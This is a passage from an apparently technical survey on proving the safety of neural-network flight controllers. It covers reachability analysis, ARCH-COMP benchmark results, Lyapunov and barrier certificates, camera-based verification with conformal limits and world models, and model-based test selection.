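*Linear bound propagation*, of which CROWN is the best-known version, bounds the network's output with two linear functions of its input instead of two fixed numbers. Suppose CROWN bounds the command in the example between $-0.1x - 0.01$ and $-0.1x + 0.01$. The next position then lies between $0.9x - 0.01$ and $0.9x + 0.01$, which gives a range of 0.80 to 1.00. Fixed limits of −0.12 and −0.08 on the same command would give a wider range of 0.78 to 1.02.

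To find such functions, CROWN works through the network one operation at a time. Weighted sums are already linear, so the error comes from the neurons. A common type, the ReLU, passes on a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one. If its input $z$ can range from −1 to 2, the line $\tfrac{2}{3}(z+1)$ lies on or above its output everywhere, and the line $z$ lies on or below it. The upper line is 0.67 too high at $z = 0$. If the input range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the neuron is linear there and adds no error. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) reduces the error of smooth neurons by replacing generic bounds with quadratic curves that are proved valid.

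A *zonotope* preserves the dependence. It represents the starting range as $1 + 0.1\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a number between −1 and 1. A tenth of that is $0.1 + 0.01\varepsilon$, with the same $\varepsilon$, so the subtraction gives $0.9 + 0.09\varepsilon$, which is exactly the range 0.81 to 0.99. With several state variables, a zonotope has several such numbers, and nonlinear operations add more to cover their approximation errors. Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of these numbers, so the set can have curved edges.

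*Taylor models* describe each later state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that contains the remaining error. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, show when extra terms help. Within a distance $r$ of a centre point $x_c$, a smooth network's output $f$ cannot exceed either of these values:

$$f(x_c) + L r \qquad\text{or}\qquad f(x_c) + \lVert \nabla f(x_c) \rVert\, r + \tfrac{1}{2} L' r^2$$

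Here $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere, $\nabla f(x_c)$ is the slope at the centre, and $L'$ limits how fast the slope can change. Suppose these are 10, 2 and 40. For $r = 0.1$, the first formula bounds the rise in the output at 1.0 and the second at 0.4. For $r = 1$, the bounds are 10 and 22, so the second is looser even though it uses more information. Entesari and Fazlyab add a third formula that uses the curvature at the centre, and take the smallest of the three bounds.

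The quadratic term also explains why *splitting* works. Halving $r$ from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the second bound from 0.4 to 0.15, which is less than half. A program can therefore divide the starting set into small boxes, follow each one separately and combine the results. The disadvantage is that this can require many boxes. For a drone with 12 state variables, halving the range of every variable produces 4,096 boxes.

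It can also help to combine the forward calculation with a backward one, as Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) do in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. The backward calculation starts from the unsafe states and computes an over-approximation of all the states that could lead to them. If that set does not overlap the starting set, no flight from the starting set can become unsafe within the time considered. The backward calculation is harder because the program has to find every input that could have produced a given output of the network.

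### A quadrotor over five seconds

ARCH-COMP is an annual "friendly competition" between verification programs, with a category for neural networks in a closed loop. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four programs on 12 problems, using identical hardware. One problem is a simulated 1.4 kg quadrotor with 12 state variables. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons sets the total thrust and two of the three torques ten times a second. Each position coordinate and each velocity component starts anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. The drone has to climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and remain there. The calculation covers five seconds, or 50 commands.

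CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, proved this in 33.4 seconds. The proof covers every state in the starting set, including those that a grid of test flights would miss. CROWN-Reach, which combines CROWN with Taylor models, also succeeded, but it split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 3,466 seconds. JuliaReach could not prove the requirement for the full starting set, but it succeeded after its developers narrowed each range from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which made the set a trillion ($100^6$) times smaller. The fourth program, immrax, has no quadrotor result in the report.

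The size of the starting set therefore matters as much for a proof as the choice of scenarios does for a test. Even CORA's proof starts with a drone that is exactly level and not rotating, so it does not cover recovery from a tilt. The requirement concerns only height, so a drone that drifted far sideways would still satisfy it. The equations leave out wind, air resistance, motor delay and obstacles, and the network receives the exact state, without sensor noise. Sasaki and colleagues do not say how this network was trained, so the policy may not come from reinforcement learning.

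The network has about 9,000 weights, more than four times as many as RAPTOR, so it is not unusually small for this kind of policy. The number of commands may be a bigger obstacle than its size. Many drone policies give 50 commands a second, so five seconds of flight takes 250 rounds of the calculation. In another ARCH-COMP problem, a network balances a pole on a cart with a new command every 0.02 seconds. Most of the programs could not solve it, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high command rate makes the over-approximations worse. CORA proved the requirement only when each of the four starting ranges was cut to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original set.

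### A docking controller and a gliding drone

None of the programs could solve the spacecraft docking problem, whose network came from reinforcement learning. The spacecraft starts between 70 and 106 m from its target along each of two axes and must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer:

$$\text{speed} \le 0.2 + 0.002054 \times \text{distance}$$

The spacecraft's motion is almost linear and its simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set may also contribute. At its nearest corner, the spacecraft is 99 m away, where the limit is 0.403 m/s, and it may already be moving at 0.396 m/s, so overestimating the speed by less than 2% is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach did prove the requirement when its developers halved the range of starting speeds. For the original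 range, there is neither a proof nor a known flight that breaks the speed limit, so its safety remains unknown.

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, tried to apply existing tools to a new aircraft rather than a prepared problem. Their drone design is a few centimetres across, is modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber, and steers by shifting its centre of mass. The network has only 11 hidden neurons and is meant to keep the glider close to a straight descending line. It learned by imitating a simple conventional controller, not by reinforcement learning.

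The group first used CORA to analyse the network and the flight together. The equations for airflow around the glider have so many nonlinear terms that the software could not store their derivatives. Even with simplified equations, the computed set exploded unless the group split the starting set and used time steps of 0.01 seconds. Some runs took more than eight hours. Only the starting height could vary, because the set exploded again when the group also varied the other five starting values.

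With these restrictions, CORA proved that one version of the network would bring the glider within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds. This version had been trained on small input changes chosen to cause the largest errors. CORA could not prove the same for the ordinary version. Kessler and colleagues caution that the two networks may also have differed in how well they imitated the original controller.

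The second approach used a verifier called Marabou to analyse the network alone, without the equations of motion. One requirement was that the network always steer downward when the glider is more than a certain distance above the line. Marabou could prove this only for distances of at least 46 units for the ordinary network and 27 for the best of the specially trained ones. For the corresponding requirement below the line, the minimum distance was 42 for every network. The glider's horizontal position in the training data ranged only from about 0.5 to 42, so Kessler and colleagues call the guaranteed region too wide to be useful.

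CORA took half a minute to analyze the quadrotor with a network of 192 hidden neurons, while analyzing the glider with a network of 11 took hours. The equations of motion can therefore limit a proof more than the network does. This matters for fast quadrotors too, because the benchmark's equations leave out aerodynamic forces that become important at high speed.

### Training policies that are easier to verify

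Engineers can also train a policy to be easier to verify. An ARCH-COMP navigation problem compares two networks of the same size that steer a simple ground robot past an obstacle to a goal in six seconds. Developers trained the first with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the second, they represented the uncertainty around each state as a set and used that set to update the weights. When a network's outputs vary little across such a set, the reachable set grows more slowly.

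| Program | Standard policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s | 22.5 s |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result listed | 32.6 s |

CORA proved the robust policy safe about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 boxes for the standard policy and 25 for the robust one. Both policies meet the requirement, so simulated flights would have given little reason to prefer the robust one.

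Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, put the reachability calculation inside the training loop. In every round of training, CROWN computes the boxes that contain the vehicle over the whole flight. The training objective rewards boxes that reach the goal and penalizes boxes that overlap obstacles or have a large volume:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vol}} = \sum_{t} \prod_{i} \left(\bar{x}_{t,i} - \underline{x}_{t,i}\right)$$

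Here $\bar{x}_{t,i}$ and $\underline{x}_{t,i}$ are the upper and lower bounds on state variable $i$ at step $t$. The group trained two policies for a simple wheeled vehicle, one with a weight of 4 on this term and one with a weight of 0.05. The vehicle moved almost identically under both policies, but CROWN's bounds were much tighter for the policy trained with the larger weight. Policies that perform about equally well can therefore differ in how easily a program can verify them.

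The same method produced a policy that steers a simulated quadrotor past two spherical obstacles to a goal in 20 steps of 0.4 seconds. The starting position can be anywhere in a cube with sides of one unit, and CROWN's boxes avoid both obstacles. This task is closer to that of Dutta and colleagues' drone than the ARCH-COMP problem is, but the aircraft model is much simpler. Its state consists only of position and velocity, and the network commands an acceleration in any direction, as if the drone did not have to tilt first. The network also learns from the computed boxes alone, without a reward from simulated flights. It remains uncertain whether the method would work with ordinary reinforcement learning on a full quadrotor model.

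### Certificates for flights of any length

The ARCH-COMP quadrotor proof covers only the first five seconds of flight. A *certificate*, which is a function of the drone's state, can remove this time limit. If the function meets certain conditions throughout a region of states, every flight that starts in a suitable part of that region has the desired property for as long as the flight lasts.

A *Lyapunov function* $V$ proves that a policy brings the drone to a target state, here $x = 0$. The conditions are

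$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne 0, \qquad V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t) \ \text{ for } x_t \ne 0$$

$V$ is like the height of a bowl whose lowest point is at the target, and every command must lower $V$. For the drone that closes a tenth of its distance to the target at each step, $V(x) = x^2$ meets all three conditions because it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and shrinks at each step to $(0.9x)^2 = 0.81x^2$.

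If the conditions hold only in a limited region, the proof must also rule out a step that carries the drone out of it. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) does this by finding $c^*$, the smallest value of $V$ among the states just outside the region. A drone that starts inside the region with $V$ below $c^*$ cannot leave, because $V$ would have to rise, which the conditions don't allow. These starting states form a certified *region of attraction*.

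For a learned policy, $V$ is often a second neural network. A training program adjusts this network until it meets the conditions at many sampled states, and a verifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates them. Any such state goes into the training data for the next round. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) use a system with just two variables to illustrate why the search is essential. A small candidate network divided the region into 16 pieces and violated the conditions in ten of them. They also proved that checking a network of this kind is co-NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly for every network.

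Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the region into cells and compute, for each cell, an upper bound on the change in $V$. If the bound is negative in every cell, $V$ decreases everywhere they checked. They leave out a small area around the target, where the decrease becomes too small to confirm numerically. Under further conditions, a proof of this kind shows that the system comes close to its target and stays there, but not that it converges exactly to the target. They tested the method on a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle.

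A *barrier function* $h$ proves that the drone never enters an unsafe state. It must be at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and the policy must never take the drone from a state where $h \ge 0$ to one where $h < 0$. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at speed $v$, can brake at 4 m/s², and must stay 1.5 m away. If $d$ is its distance from the wall, a suitable barrier is

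$$h = d - 1.5 - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}$$

The last term is the braking distance, which is 2 m at 4 m/s. At that speed, $h$ reaches zero when the drone is 3.5 m from the wall. At 3 m the drone still meets the safety requirement, but $h$ is −0.5 and even full braking cannot prevent a violation. A policy passes the check only if it always starts braking in time.

### Certificates for quadrotor models

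Most certificates for quadrotors have covered simplified models. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane, controlled by a small network and paired with a quadratic Lyapunov function. One version added a second network that estimates the state from incomplete measurements. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to write certificates and separate proof-checking software to verify them, so an error by the language model cannot produce a false proof. It covers harder cases, including quadrotors in two and three dimensions for which earlier work had reported no formal certificate of this type.

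Harapanahalli and colleagues produced one of the strongest recent results, for a three-dimensional quadrotor with ten state variables. Their certificate shows *contraction*, which means that any two flights under the same policy move closer together, provided they and the shortest path between them stay inside a certain region. It therefore proves that small errors die out throughout the region, instead of estimating their growth from examples. Along each axis, the region covers positions within 10 m of the centre and velocities up to 5 m/s. It also covers tilts up to 22.5 degrees in roll and pitch. Training the policy and the certificate together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. A simple check of the final condition would have meant checking more than $10^{30}$ matrices, but an older theorem reduces the number to 1,024.

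The guarantee is weaker than the size of the region suggests. The certificate defines its own measure of distance, and the proof guarantees only that this distance shrinks by 10% per second. It can differ from ordinary distance by a factor of up to $\sqrt{50}$, about 7, so the proof allows an error to grow to seven times its initial size and to take 20 seconds to fall back below its initial size. The simulated flights behaved well, but some left the certified region, which the proof does not rule out. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave that problem, and limits on the size of the commands, to future work. Their policy sets the drone's rates of tilt and turn directly, so the proof also assumes that a lower-level controller carries out these commands perfectly. They did not use reinforcement learning or fly a real drone.

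For obstacle avoidance, *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) tested a learned barrier function on a simulated quadrotor. CBFs are control barrier functions, which a program uses during flight to correct commands that would make $h$ negative. The barrier condition held at 99.1% of the individual states checked near hover, compared with 69.6% for an earlier design. With the barrier alone, 5 of 576 flights hit an obstacle, by at most 6.6 cm. None did when the drone also had an extra check on each command and an emergency brake, which intervened in 2 to 13% of steps. The barrier condition was only tested at sampled states, not proved, and these additions have no proof either.

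### The model and the real drone

Each of these proofs applies to a set of equations, and small differences between equations can reverse the result. In ARCH-COMP's pendulum problem, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that a network meets its requirement, but the fourth program, immrax, found that the same network violates it. Its version of the problem lets the network change its command continuously, while the others hold each command for 0.05 seconds. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a small neural network that approximates the motion of a planar quadrotor replaces its equations to make the proof easier to compute, so the result applies to an approximation of a model of the aircraft.

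The usual reply is that the model can include a range of errors. Akinwande and colleagues write the next state as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \big(F(x_t) + u(x_t) + \epsilon\big)\,\delta$$

where $F$ describes the drone's own motion, $u$ the effect of the policy, $\delta$ the length of the step, and $\epsilon$ any disturbance from a chosen set. The proof must hold for every possible sequence of disturbances in that set, including the worst one. Domain randomization only samples disturbances, so it could easily miss a rare sequence of gusts that pushes the drone at exactly the wrong moments.

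In the earlier example, suppose the wind can move the drone by up to 2 cm during each step:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.02$$

The drone may never settle at its target, but once it is within 20 cm it stays within 20 cm, because $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.2$. If the wind can move it by 10 cm per step, the guaranteed distance rises to 1 m. A drone that must stay within 50 cm of its target would therefore pass with the 2 cm wind limit but not with the 10 cm limit. The proof's usefulness depends on the measured limit on $w$, and setting that limit higher than necessary may make the requirement impossible to prove.

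The disturbances in the available results are tiny or absent. The ARCH-COMP quadrotor problem has none. A wheeled-vehicle problem includes an unknown acceleration error of up to 0.0001, but JuliaReach treats the error as constant over the whole run, so its proof does not cover an error that changes over time. By comparison, if thrust is proportional to throttle, the 20% error in hover throttle that left one simulated drone 64 cm too low is a vertical acceleration error of roughly 2 m/s².

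The model can include errors in the drone's estimate of its own state in the same way, by letting the network's input differ from the true state by up to a fixed amount. Dutta and colleagues' drone would need an allowance of 3 m for its position, twice the clearance in the example safety requirement. Other effects are harder to express as a limit. The air from a drone's propellers moved the leaves, so the position of these obstacles depended on the drone's own flight, and a larger allowance for wind would not have covered them.

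The reply is therefore right in principle, and it changes the purpose of flight tests. The model's equations are never exactly correct, but a disturbance set lets the proof allow for errors up to a limit instead of assuming there are none. Engineers can then test whether the errors stay within that limit by flying the drone and comparing each measured movement with the model's prediction.

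## Mathematical proofs for policies that fly by camera

A reachability proof repeatedly passes a range of possible drone states through the policy network and the equations of motion. If the policy relies on camera images, each round must first work out the range of images the camera could produce from those states. No complete equation exists for this step, because an image also depends on the light, the weather and the surfaces of everything in view.

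Researchers have tried three ways around this. They set a limit on the error of the position estimated from the image, they replace the camera with a geometric model or a trained image generator, or they train a compact *world model* to predict the images and verify it together with the policy. Most of the experiments involve cars, taxiing aircraft or standard toy tasks. Only one of the guarantees described below is for a simulated quadrotor, and none is for a real one.

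### Why a range for each pixel is not enough

The simplest description of a set of images gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value. Suppose one row of a depth image has ten pixels. A pole 3 m away fills one of them, and the other nine show a wall 8 m away. The drone's sideways position is uncertain, so the pole could be in any of the ten pixels, and the camera can produce ten different rows. But if each pixel can independently be 3 m or 8 m, the description allows $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ rows, including one with no pole and one in which all ten pixels show 3 m.

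The computed range of commands must also include the policy's responses to these impossible rows. One of those responses is to fly straight on as if the pole were absent, so the proof fails even if the policy handles all ten real rows correctly. Interval arithmetic has the same weakness with states, but images make it much worse. In a fixed scene, all 20,736 pixels in Dutta and colleagues' depth images depend on the same six numbers, which describe the camera's position and orientation.

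Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the sources of this excess in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. In four simulated tasks, none with a drone, the image model and the policy together caused 67% to 78% of it on average, and the equations of motion caused the rest. For the largest starting sets, the image model and the policy caused 83% to 96%.

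*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) points out that safety requirements are also hard to define in terms of pixels. A requirement such as staying 1.5 m from a wall concerns the drone's state, so a proof must link states to images.

### Proving safety for every error up to a limit

Some designs use one network to estimate the state from the image and a separate controller to choose the command. A proof can then leave out the images and assume only that the estimate is the true state plus an error $e$ no larger than some limit $\bar e$.

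In the earlier braking example, a drone flying at 4 m/s had to start braking 3.5 m from the wall to stop 1.5 m away. If its distance estimate can be 0.5 m too high, a controller that brakes at an estimated 3.5 m may start braking when the drone is 3 m from the wall, and the drone then stops 1 m away. The controller passes if it brakes at an estimated 4 m.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply this idea to whole journeys. Their method works backwards in time over a grid of states. Let $l(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, $\pi$ the controller and $f$ the equations of motion. In small time steps $\delta$, the calculation is

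$$V(x,t) = \min\Big( l(x),\ \min_{|e| \le \bar e} V\big(x + f(x, \pi(x+e))\,\delta,\ t+\delta\big) \Big)$$

1. At the end of the journey, set $V$ equal to the margin $l$ at every grid point.
2. Go back one time step. For each grid point, find the allowed error that leads to the next state with the lowest $V$.
3. Store that value or the point's own margin, whichever is smaller.
4. Repeat until the calculation reaches the start of the journey.

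If $V$ is still positive at the starting state, no sequence of allowed errors can cause a failure, though the grid makes this result approximate. As the time step shrinks toward zero, this rule becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which gives the method its name.

Lin and colleagues first tested a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s on a runway that extends 10 m to each side of the centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from images, and a one-line formula sets the steering. The proof uses only the network's measured errors, so the size of the network doesn't matter. Each calculation covered 20 seconds of taxiing on a grid of about a million states and took at most 2 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU). The proof succeeded with error limits that included 99.68% of the errors in a test set. With limits that included 99.7%, the same controller failed, but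 others with different steering settings passed.

The other vehicle is a simulated lunar rover that drives among obstacles in the dark, where its position error grows by 10 cm per second until it turns on its headlights. Its controller is a network that imitates a conventional planner. The program uses CROWN to bound the network's commands over all allowed errors at each grid point, then assumes the worst command within those bounds. This step took about 30 minutes, and the backward calculation took another 20 seconds. The result shows how long the rover can safely drive without its lights. In a simpler version, where the network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, the region marked as possibly unsafe by a verifier that follows sets of states was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the program's.

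The group also simulated the conventional planner with random errors, 10,000 times from each grid point. These simulations missed many unsafe starting states, even though the results seemed reliable because they hardly changed after the first thousand runs. Random errors partly cancel out, whereas the worst case may be an estimate that is wrong in the same direction for several seconds.

The grid is the main obstacle for quadrotors. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points, but a quadrotor's twelve would need $10^{24}$. The error limit also has no clear meaning for a policy that converts images into commands without estimating the state.

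*VISION-SLS* (2026) applies error limits to a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables and an onboard colour camera. The method designs the controller to fit these limits instead of checking a finished policy. It computes a tube around the planned path that allows for errors in both perception and the motion model, and keeps the tube clear of obstacles. In every trial, the drone reached its goal without breaking a constraint. A version that did not allow for these errors succeeded in 29.47% of trials.

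### From measured errors to a limit

*Conformal prediction* is a way to choose the error limit from a sample of measurements. It turns $n$ measured errors into a limit that the next error will respect with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. The limit is the $k$-th smallest measured error, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a drone's position estimate had these errors in 19 test images, in centimetres and in order of size:

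4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 19, 21, 24, 28, 33, 42

For a probability of 95%, $k = 20 \times 0.95 = 19$, so the limit is 42 cm. For 90%, $k = 18$ and the limit is 33 cm. These limits hold for any error distribution, provided the next image comes from the same conditions as the other 19. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 42 cm only if it takes the top place, which has a probability of at most 1 in 20.

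This probability applies to one image, but a flight uses many. Lin and colleagues' figure of 99.68% illustrates the problem, although it is a share of the observed test errors and not a conformal limit. At 12 images a second, a 20-second flight uses 240 images. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one exceeded the limit would be $1 - 0.9968^{240}$, or 54%. Successive images usually have similar errors, so large errors would occur in fewer flights but last longer in each.

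The solution is to record the largest error of each test flight and apply the formula to those maxima. With 19 flights, the limit holds throughout the next flight with a probability of at least 95%. If a proof shows that the drone is safe for every error up to this limit, the flight is safe with at least the same probability, provided the equations of motion are right. A probability of 99.9% requires at least 999 test flights. The same policy should steer the drone in all of them, because another policy would take it to different places and produce different images.

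### What happens when the light or weather changes

The ranking argument fails if the next flight takes place in different conditions. Suppose the 19 errors were measured in daylight, and dusk doubles every error. An error at dusk then exceeds 42 cm if the daylight error was above 21 cm, as four of the 19 were. The true rate of exceeding the limit is therefore about 21% rather than 5%. The proof is still correct for errors up to 42 cm, but about a fifth of the images now have larger errors.

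Adding dusk flights to the sample helps only in part, because the stated probability is an average over all the conditions sampled. If 2% of the images come from fog and the error is always large in fog, a 95% limit can hold overall and still fail in every foggy image. An operator who needs the guarantee in fog has to collect a sample of foggy images and calculate a separate limit from it.

### Computing the images from geometry

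If the camera looks at an object of known shape, a program can compute an error limit from geometry, without a statistical sample. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) does this for flat objects such as runway markings and road signs. The program divides all possible camera positions and orientations into boxes and, for each box, computes every pixel that the object could occupy. When an image arrives, the program discards the boxes that are inconsistent with it and uses the object's corners to narrow down the rest.

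They tested the method on 100 simulated views from a landing aircraft and 138 real images of a road sign, and the computed region contained the true camera position every time. Preparing for the landing views took 10 minutes to 2 hours, depending on the marking. Each image then took 2 to 3 seconds on a laptop processor, whereas a drone that issues 12 commands a second has only 0.08 seconds for each.

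For the best marking, the remaining region averaged 0.16% of the original volume. The volume has six dimensions, so a region of this size can still span 34% of the range along each axis ($0.34^6 \approx 0.0016$).

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, use similar geometry to certify a neural network that estimates the camera's position. The network has four convolutional layers followed by layers of 512, 256 and 9 neurons. They computed an image of a road sign for each of 1.58 million camera positions and orientations on a grid, and found a largest position error of 375.4 mm. For positions between grid points, they add a margin that depends on the grid spacing of 50 mm and on how fast the image and the network's estimate can change:

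$$375.4 + 50 \times (0.1651 + 1) = 433.7 \text{ mm}$$

The network's median error was 57 mm, so the certified limit is more than seven times the typical error. For small-scale runway markings viewed from 1.2 to 4 m away, the limit was 2.03 m, exceeding the 1.5 m clearance in the example requirement. A standard geometric method had a median error of 5 mm for the road sign, but it gave a usable answer for only 82% of the images, and some of those answers had the orientation wrong by up to 82 degrees.

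Both methods reduce the image to black and white and allow only a limited number of wrong pixels. Santa Cruz and colleagues point out that a large object in front of the sign or a general change in lighting can cause more wrong pixels than the limit allows, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

Real surroundings contain more than one flat sign, so *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses *Gaussian splats*, which represent a scene as many soft, coloured blobs fitted to photographs. For a range of camera positions and angles, the program uses CROWN to compute a lower and an upper limit on each pixel's colour. When any of several blobs could be in front, adding up all the possibilities can make a pixel's upper limit unrealistically white, so the group replaced the sorting of blobs by distance with a formula that reduces this effect. The program handles scenes with more than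 750,000 blobs, but the paper does not verify a policy.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) connects computed images to a policy and the equations of motion. Its method moves each object in the image separately and bounds each pixel with linear functions, the same technique CROWN applies to networks. The test systems are a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum and a two-link arm, all standard toy tasks.

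### Learned image generators

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) learns from examples to produce realistic images. In verification, it takes the vehicle's state and a few random numbers and outputs an image. The random numbers represent everything in the image that can vary when the state is fixed. Because the GAN is also a neural network, a verifier can bound it together with the policy.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies a simulated car that has to stop before an obstacle. An existing generative adversarial network (GAN) with 430,000 weights replaces the camera. A second network estimates the distance to the obstacle from each 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, with hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons, then sets the brakes 20 times a second.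 The car starts up to 60 m from the obstacle at up to 30 m/s, and the paper divides these starting conditions into 10,000 cells.

For each cell, the program first simulates thousands of random starts to look for a crash. If it finds none, it tries the forward calculation, then smaller cells, and then a backward calculation from the crash states. This method decided every cell, while an earlier one had left 38% of the range undecided. It proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. Most of those crashes were unavoidable, because even at full braking, 7.93 m/s² in this model, no controller could stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting range. The calculation took 1,043 GPU-hours, or about six weeks on a single GPU.

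The result covers only the images the GAN can produce, and it's hard to tell which conditions those images represent. Each of the GAN's four random numbers ranges from −0.01 to 0.01, which doesn't correspond to any particular amount of sunlight or rain. The images were also poor, scoring 0.449 against simulator images the group had set aside for testing, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

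### World models with physical inputs

Akinwande and colleagues then replaced the GAN with a world model whose only inputs are the car's state and the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The model has 28,591 weights, about 1/130 as many as the existing GAN for colour images, and its images scored 0.823 for similarity. Because the proof lets the sun's height change at every step, it covers any sequence of heights in that range. The model has no inputs for rain or fog.

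After 550 GPU-hours on colour images, the program had proved 4,677 of the 10,000 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. Almost all of the rest were still unanalysed. The group estimates that deciding every cell would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

These results depend on a small, simple network for estimating distance, with 98,000 weights and an average error of 38 cm. The original network for this task has 1.73 million weights and an average error of 17 cm. In about ten GPU-hours, the program verified 120 cells with the small network and 10 with the large one. A manufacturer might therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

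Geng and colleagues went further and removed all variation from their world model, so that each state produces exactly one image. They trained it to reproduce the pixels that most affect the policy's command and to make the policy respond to the generated images as it does to the originals. The world model has about 31,000 weights, and the policies, trained by reinforcement learning, have about 37,000. The images are 96 by 96 pixels.

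With a time limit of 400 or 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, the program left 1% of the starting set undecided for a car climbing a hill, 4% for a pendulum, 8% for a pole on a cart and 56% for a braking car. The result for the pole depended on which variable the program divided into smaller ranges. The cart's speed hardly affects the requirement and can't be seen in a single image, but it changes all the later images. A rule that chose variables by their effect on the requirement usually ignored the speed and left 63% undecided.

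Removing the variation narrows the computed sets, but the proof then covers only one appearance of the scene. Geng and colleagues expect difficulties with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting. Both groups state that their guarantees apply to the system with the world model in place of the camera. They measured how closely the model matches the camera but did not prove a limit on the difference.

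### How far these results are from a camera drone

The table compares the size of these proofs with a flight that nobody has verified, in which Dutta and colleagues' drone flew 25 m at 3 m/s.

| System | State variables | Pixels | Commands | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart (Geng and colleagues) | 4 | 9,216 | 20 | 0.4 s |
| Braking car (Akinwande and colleagues) | 2 | 1,024 | 238 | 11.9 s |
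| Dutta and colleagues' drone | 12 | 20,736 | 100 | 8.3 s |

Proofs can nearly handle the number of pixels and the length of flight required, although no experiment has combined the two. The number of state variables is a bigger problem. The braking car needed 10,000 cells for two variables. Dividing each of a drone's twelve variables into just four parts would give almost 17 million cells, and checking them would take about 1.7 million GPU-hours at the car's average GPU time per cell.

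The scenes are also much simpler. The car approaches one stationary obstacle on a simulated road, whereas Dutta and colleagues' program placed pillars, panels and walls at random. A proof for all such courses would have to treat each obstacle's position as another variable. A proof for one known place, such as a factory that a drone inspects every day, seems more realistic. *SOUS VIDE* (2024) already trains drone policies on images from Gaussian splat scenes made from video, so the same scene could in principle be used for both training and proof. The rendered images would still differ from the camera's. *QuantileGS* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the colour errors in such images.

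Most of these drone policies use depth cameras, which may make them easier to verify than policies that use colour cameras, although none of the experiments above uses a depth camera. An ideal depth image depends only on the shapes in the scene, so the proof would not need the height of the sun as an input. It would still have to allow for ragged edges in real depth images and for thin objects that the camera misses. If the camera misses a cable across the drone's path, the drone can hit it, so no sound proof could show that the policy avoids collisions there.

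## Choosing tests from a model of the task or a hazard analysis

Proofs for camera drones are still limited to simple scenes, so developers depend on tests, but they can run only a tiny fraction of the possible scenarios. If they choose scenarios at random, many flights take place where almost any command is safe. A drone in open air, 10 m from the nearest wall, passes whether it turns left or right, so developers learn little about its policy from the flight. They can instead work out in advance where a wrong command would do the most harm, using a model of the task or an analysis of how accidents could happen.

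### Querying the decisions that matter most

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use a finite model, which lists every state, the commands available in it, and the probability of each transition. The policy has to be deterministic, so that it always gives the same command in the same state. A test is a query: the program passes one state to the policy and records the command. With a safety requirement such as avoiding collisions with a probability of at least 95%, the program works as follows:

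1. For every state, compute a best-case and a worst-case probability of staying safe. The best case assumes that the policy gives the safest command in every state the program has not yet queried, and the worst case assumes the most dangerous one.
2. Mark a state as safe if its worst case meets the requirement, and as unsafe if even its best case does not.
3. Rank the states by how much a single command can change the best case.
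4. Query the policy in the highest-ranked states.
5. Delete the commands that the policy did not choose there from the model, and return to step 1.

If $e(s,a)$ is the best-case probability of staying safe after command $a$ in state $s$, the rank is

$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_a e(s,a) - \min_a e(s,a)$$

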